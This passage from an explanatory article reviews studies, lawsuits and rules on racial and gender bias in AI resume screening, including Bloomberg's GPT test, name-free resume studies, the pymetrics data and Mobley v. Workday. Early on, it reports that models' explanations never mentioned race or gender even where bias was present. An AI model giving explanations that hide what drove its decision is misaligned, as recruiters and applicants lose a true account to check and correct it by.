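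Their prompts were also minimal, and more realistic ones can bring out bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview a candidate and told them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added a description of Meta's location and company culture, GPT-4o and two other leading models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

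Asking the models to reason before answering removed that gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black candidates and women. The researchers searched the written explanations from conditions with significant bias and found none that mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter reading them would have seen no sign of the bias.

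## OpenAI's response, hiring software in use and the public debate

OpenAI told Bloomberg that results from an unmodified model might not reflect how customers use GPT. It added that businesses could adjust the models or remove names from resumes, and that its policy barred automated hiring decisions. Removing names would have eliminated the effect Bloomberg measured. Later studies found that language models can often infer ethnicity or gender from a resume without a name, but the studies' findings differ on whether this changes who gets selected. The largest study of real applicants, which examined different software, found adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the jobs it could check. This impact was not visible in the pooled figures.

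### Customized models and automated decisions

The objection about out-of-the-box models, which ZDNET reported, is reasonable. A vendor that builds a screening tool on GPT can write detailed instructions, train the model further on its own data or filter its answers, and Bloomberg tested none of these. But customization can also add bias, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added a company description to a simple prompt. Bloomberg's results don't show whether a finished product would be more or less biased than the underlying model. Only tests of finished products could settle that, and outside researchers rarely get access to the products.

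A ban on automated decisions would probably not cover a tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter who makes the final choice. But if the recruiter reads only the top of the list, as is likely with thousands of applications, the tool has effectively rejected everyone else. In a survey by MyPerfectResume, a resume-writing service, 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50% of applications before anyone reviewed them, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

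### Removing names

In Bloomberg's test, only the names distinguished the eight groups, so without them GPT would have had no basis for preferring any group. Real resumes contain other clues to an applicant's group. Goodman's *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* describes a resume screener that Amazon trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. It learned to mark down references to women's colleges and to activities such as women's basketball, and deleting the applicants' names would not have prevented this.

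AI-written resumes can carry less obvious clues to an applicant's gender. *Automating inequality?*, a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, tested this in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 resumes across 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

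The screening results in that paper resemble Bloomberg's job-by-job pattern. The average gap between men and women was near zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. The pattern varied with the model and whether the prompt stated a gender or only implied it through a name. Asking for gender-neutral treatment left much of the bias in place. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the biases accumulate from resume writing to screening and also affect recommended salaries.

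Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found a similar signal in German. They combined 30 anonymous profiles of real job seekers with 40 names and had several models write a resume for each combination. They then deleted the names and contact details, converted gendered job titles to neutral forms and trained a classifier on the remaining words. The classifier still reliably separated resumes written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words for each group. The signal distinguishing German from Turkish names was much weaker.

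If an AI tool is given an applicant's name and writes the resume, deleting the name afterward may therefore not remove the signal it left in the text. But both studies trained classifiers to find that signal, and a screening model might not detect it or act on it.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 screening models. They wrote 100 resumes without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. The models could infer both ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. A stated language was enough for them to infer ethnicity, and they inferred gender mostly from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

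The models also treated the groups differently in two tests. In one, they compared each resume with a version without the added details and could declare a tie. In the other, they scored resumes separately, and the researchers recorded how often each group got the top score for a job. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. Resumes with details associated with Chinese and White men did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian applicants generally did worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gap.

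Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped details, such as a robotics club for men and baking for women, so the gaps they found reflect how models respond to strong cues. Some of these details may suggest relevant skills, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the gaps, because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a separate check on four models, they varied only the stated language, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often.

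A later study suggests that removing the language field might help. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every resume the same language entry and varied only the descriptions of community work, activities and interests. They tested nine open-weight models on 620 resumes for jobs in Sydney. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but when the cues were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

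Identifying an applicant's background had no detectable effect on screening. Scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most models shortlisted everyone, so the shortlisting test could hardly have revealed a bias. Chen and Xiao also calculated how often each group got the top score, as Tan and colleagues had, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a gap of similar size. The two studies used different models, groups and cues, so the stated languages may not explain their different results.

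Chen and Xiao also found that a test can create an apparent bias. When they made models choose between two resumes, one group's selection rate was 39% of the Anglo rate. The difference disappeared when they allowed ties. They traced the difference to the order of the resumes and a preference for more complete ones. Bloomberg also required a ranking, but it shuffled the order and put a name on every resume, so neither problem should have favored a particular group.

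Removing names is still an easy precaution. In a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2026) concluded that masking demographic information can reduce unfair treatment but that employers must still monitor outcomes by group. An employer that discards the information can't monitor outcomes this way. Goodman argues that audits require applicants to disclose private information and let employers keep it. An employer could store this information separately and withhold it from the model.

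### OpenAI's study of its own users

Seven months after Bloomberg's article, OpenAI published a study of a different question, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), which examined whether the chatbot gives different answers to users with different names. The company calls this first-person fairness. It uses the term third-person fairness for decisions that institutions make about other people, and gives resume screening as an example.

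OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for patterns in millions of real requests so that its researchers did not have to read the conversations. OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of answers by the gender, race or ethnicity that a name suggested. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. In a check on public chats, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones.

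These rates provide little information about hiring. If a recruiter asked ChatGPT to rank eight applicants, OpenAI's test would vary the recruiter's name, whereas Bloomberg varied the applicants' names. The two tests also measured different outcomes. Rankings can put one group first less often without containing any stereotyped language, so a rater who looked at a single answer would see nothing wrong.

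### Data from real applicants

The best evidence on hiring software in use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They obtained records from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

The software assessed applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. It was not GPT and did not read resumes. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played the games from how random people in its database played them. Employers typically rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

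Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold, and an earlier analysis by the company had also found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines require, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, described this percentage as a share of all jobs in the dataset, which had 1,746.

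The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. The researchers found adverse impact on Asian applicants in 5.32% of positions, which received 14.74% of that group's applications.

Chance is unlikely to explain much of this. The researchers counted a disparity only if it was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The same procedure found adverse impact on White applicants in only 0.5% of positions.

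The results also varied by occupation:

| Occupation group | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 8 (16.7%) |
| Management | 34 | 5 (14.7%) |
| Business and financial operations | 115 | 16 (13.9%) |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 3 (7.3%) |
| Sales | 64 | 2 (3.1%) |

The table's results somewhat resemble Bloomberg's, in which GPT ranked Black names first least often for the software engineer and financial analyst jobs. The resemblance is loose because several of the counts are small and more than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code. Financial analysts and HR specialists also belong to the same occupation group, so the table cannot show the contrast Bloomberg found between those two jobs.

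Both studies support auditing each job separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If an auditor combined the results for both jobs, the tool could appear fair. Bloomberg's reporters likewise found that the direction of bias varied across their four jobs. The disparities at pymetrics were more consistent, rarely disadvantaging White applicants, but pooling the jobs still diluted them.

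Bloomberg could attribute differences in GPT's rankings to names, but its test didn't affect anyone's job. Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics data on decisions that affected real people, but had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Their results show adverse impact, which doesn't depend on its cause, but they don't show that the software treated equally able applicants differently. The researchers also lacked data on race for about 60% of applicants, and expect that this led them to underestimate the total.

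The pymetrics data are also relevant to OpenAI's suggestion that businesses could adjust its models. Pymetrics trained models for particular clients and tried to remove bias from each model, but adverse impact still appeared, even though the games contained no names.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the software rejected some applicants repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. In the 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues, where no single vendor screened all the applications, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether GPT-based tools also reject the same applicants repeatedly.

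### How the article was received

Legal commentary appeared within about a week. Chang applied the four-fifths rule to the software engineer result. The comparison shows how large the gap was, but an experiment with invented applicants and no employer can't prove that anyone broke the law.

Caren, Lerner, and Armstrong and colleagues followed with their own analyses in 2024. ZDNET cited Bloomberg's findings as an example of bias in workplace AI. It wrote that GPT-3.5 had ranked 1,000 resumes, but Bloomberg's reporters had asked it to rank eight resumes 1,000 times.

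The article and Bloomberg's earlier investigation of Stable Diffusion jointly won the Online Journalism Awards prize for technology reporting by a large newsroom. For the earlier project, the reporters generated more than 5,000 images of workers and of people associated with crime, and compared them with US government data. The judges called the work a "social service" and praised its clear presentation. They didn't address the dispute over statistical significance in their published comments.

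### Mobley v. Workday and current rules

The main US court case about AI screening began in 2023, before Bloomberg's article, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday. He said employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin declined to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims concerning Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain, according to Sellers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday says it looks only at job qualifications, but the disability claim is about other details acting as proxies for a protected trait, which can also happen when names are removed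 from resumes.

On November 10, Workday asked Lin to bar the plaintiffs from suing on behalf of what could be millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Like OpenAI, it emphasized its customers' role, saying each employer chooses which features to turn on and whom to reject. It also argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

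Rules written for hiring software remain limited. In the United States, a 2025 executive order called liability for adverse impact into question, and a proposal would rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of hiring tools, but employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, which can hide the disparities their study found. The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
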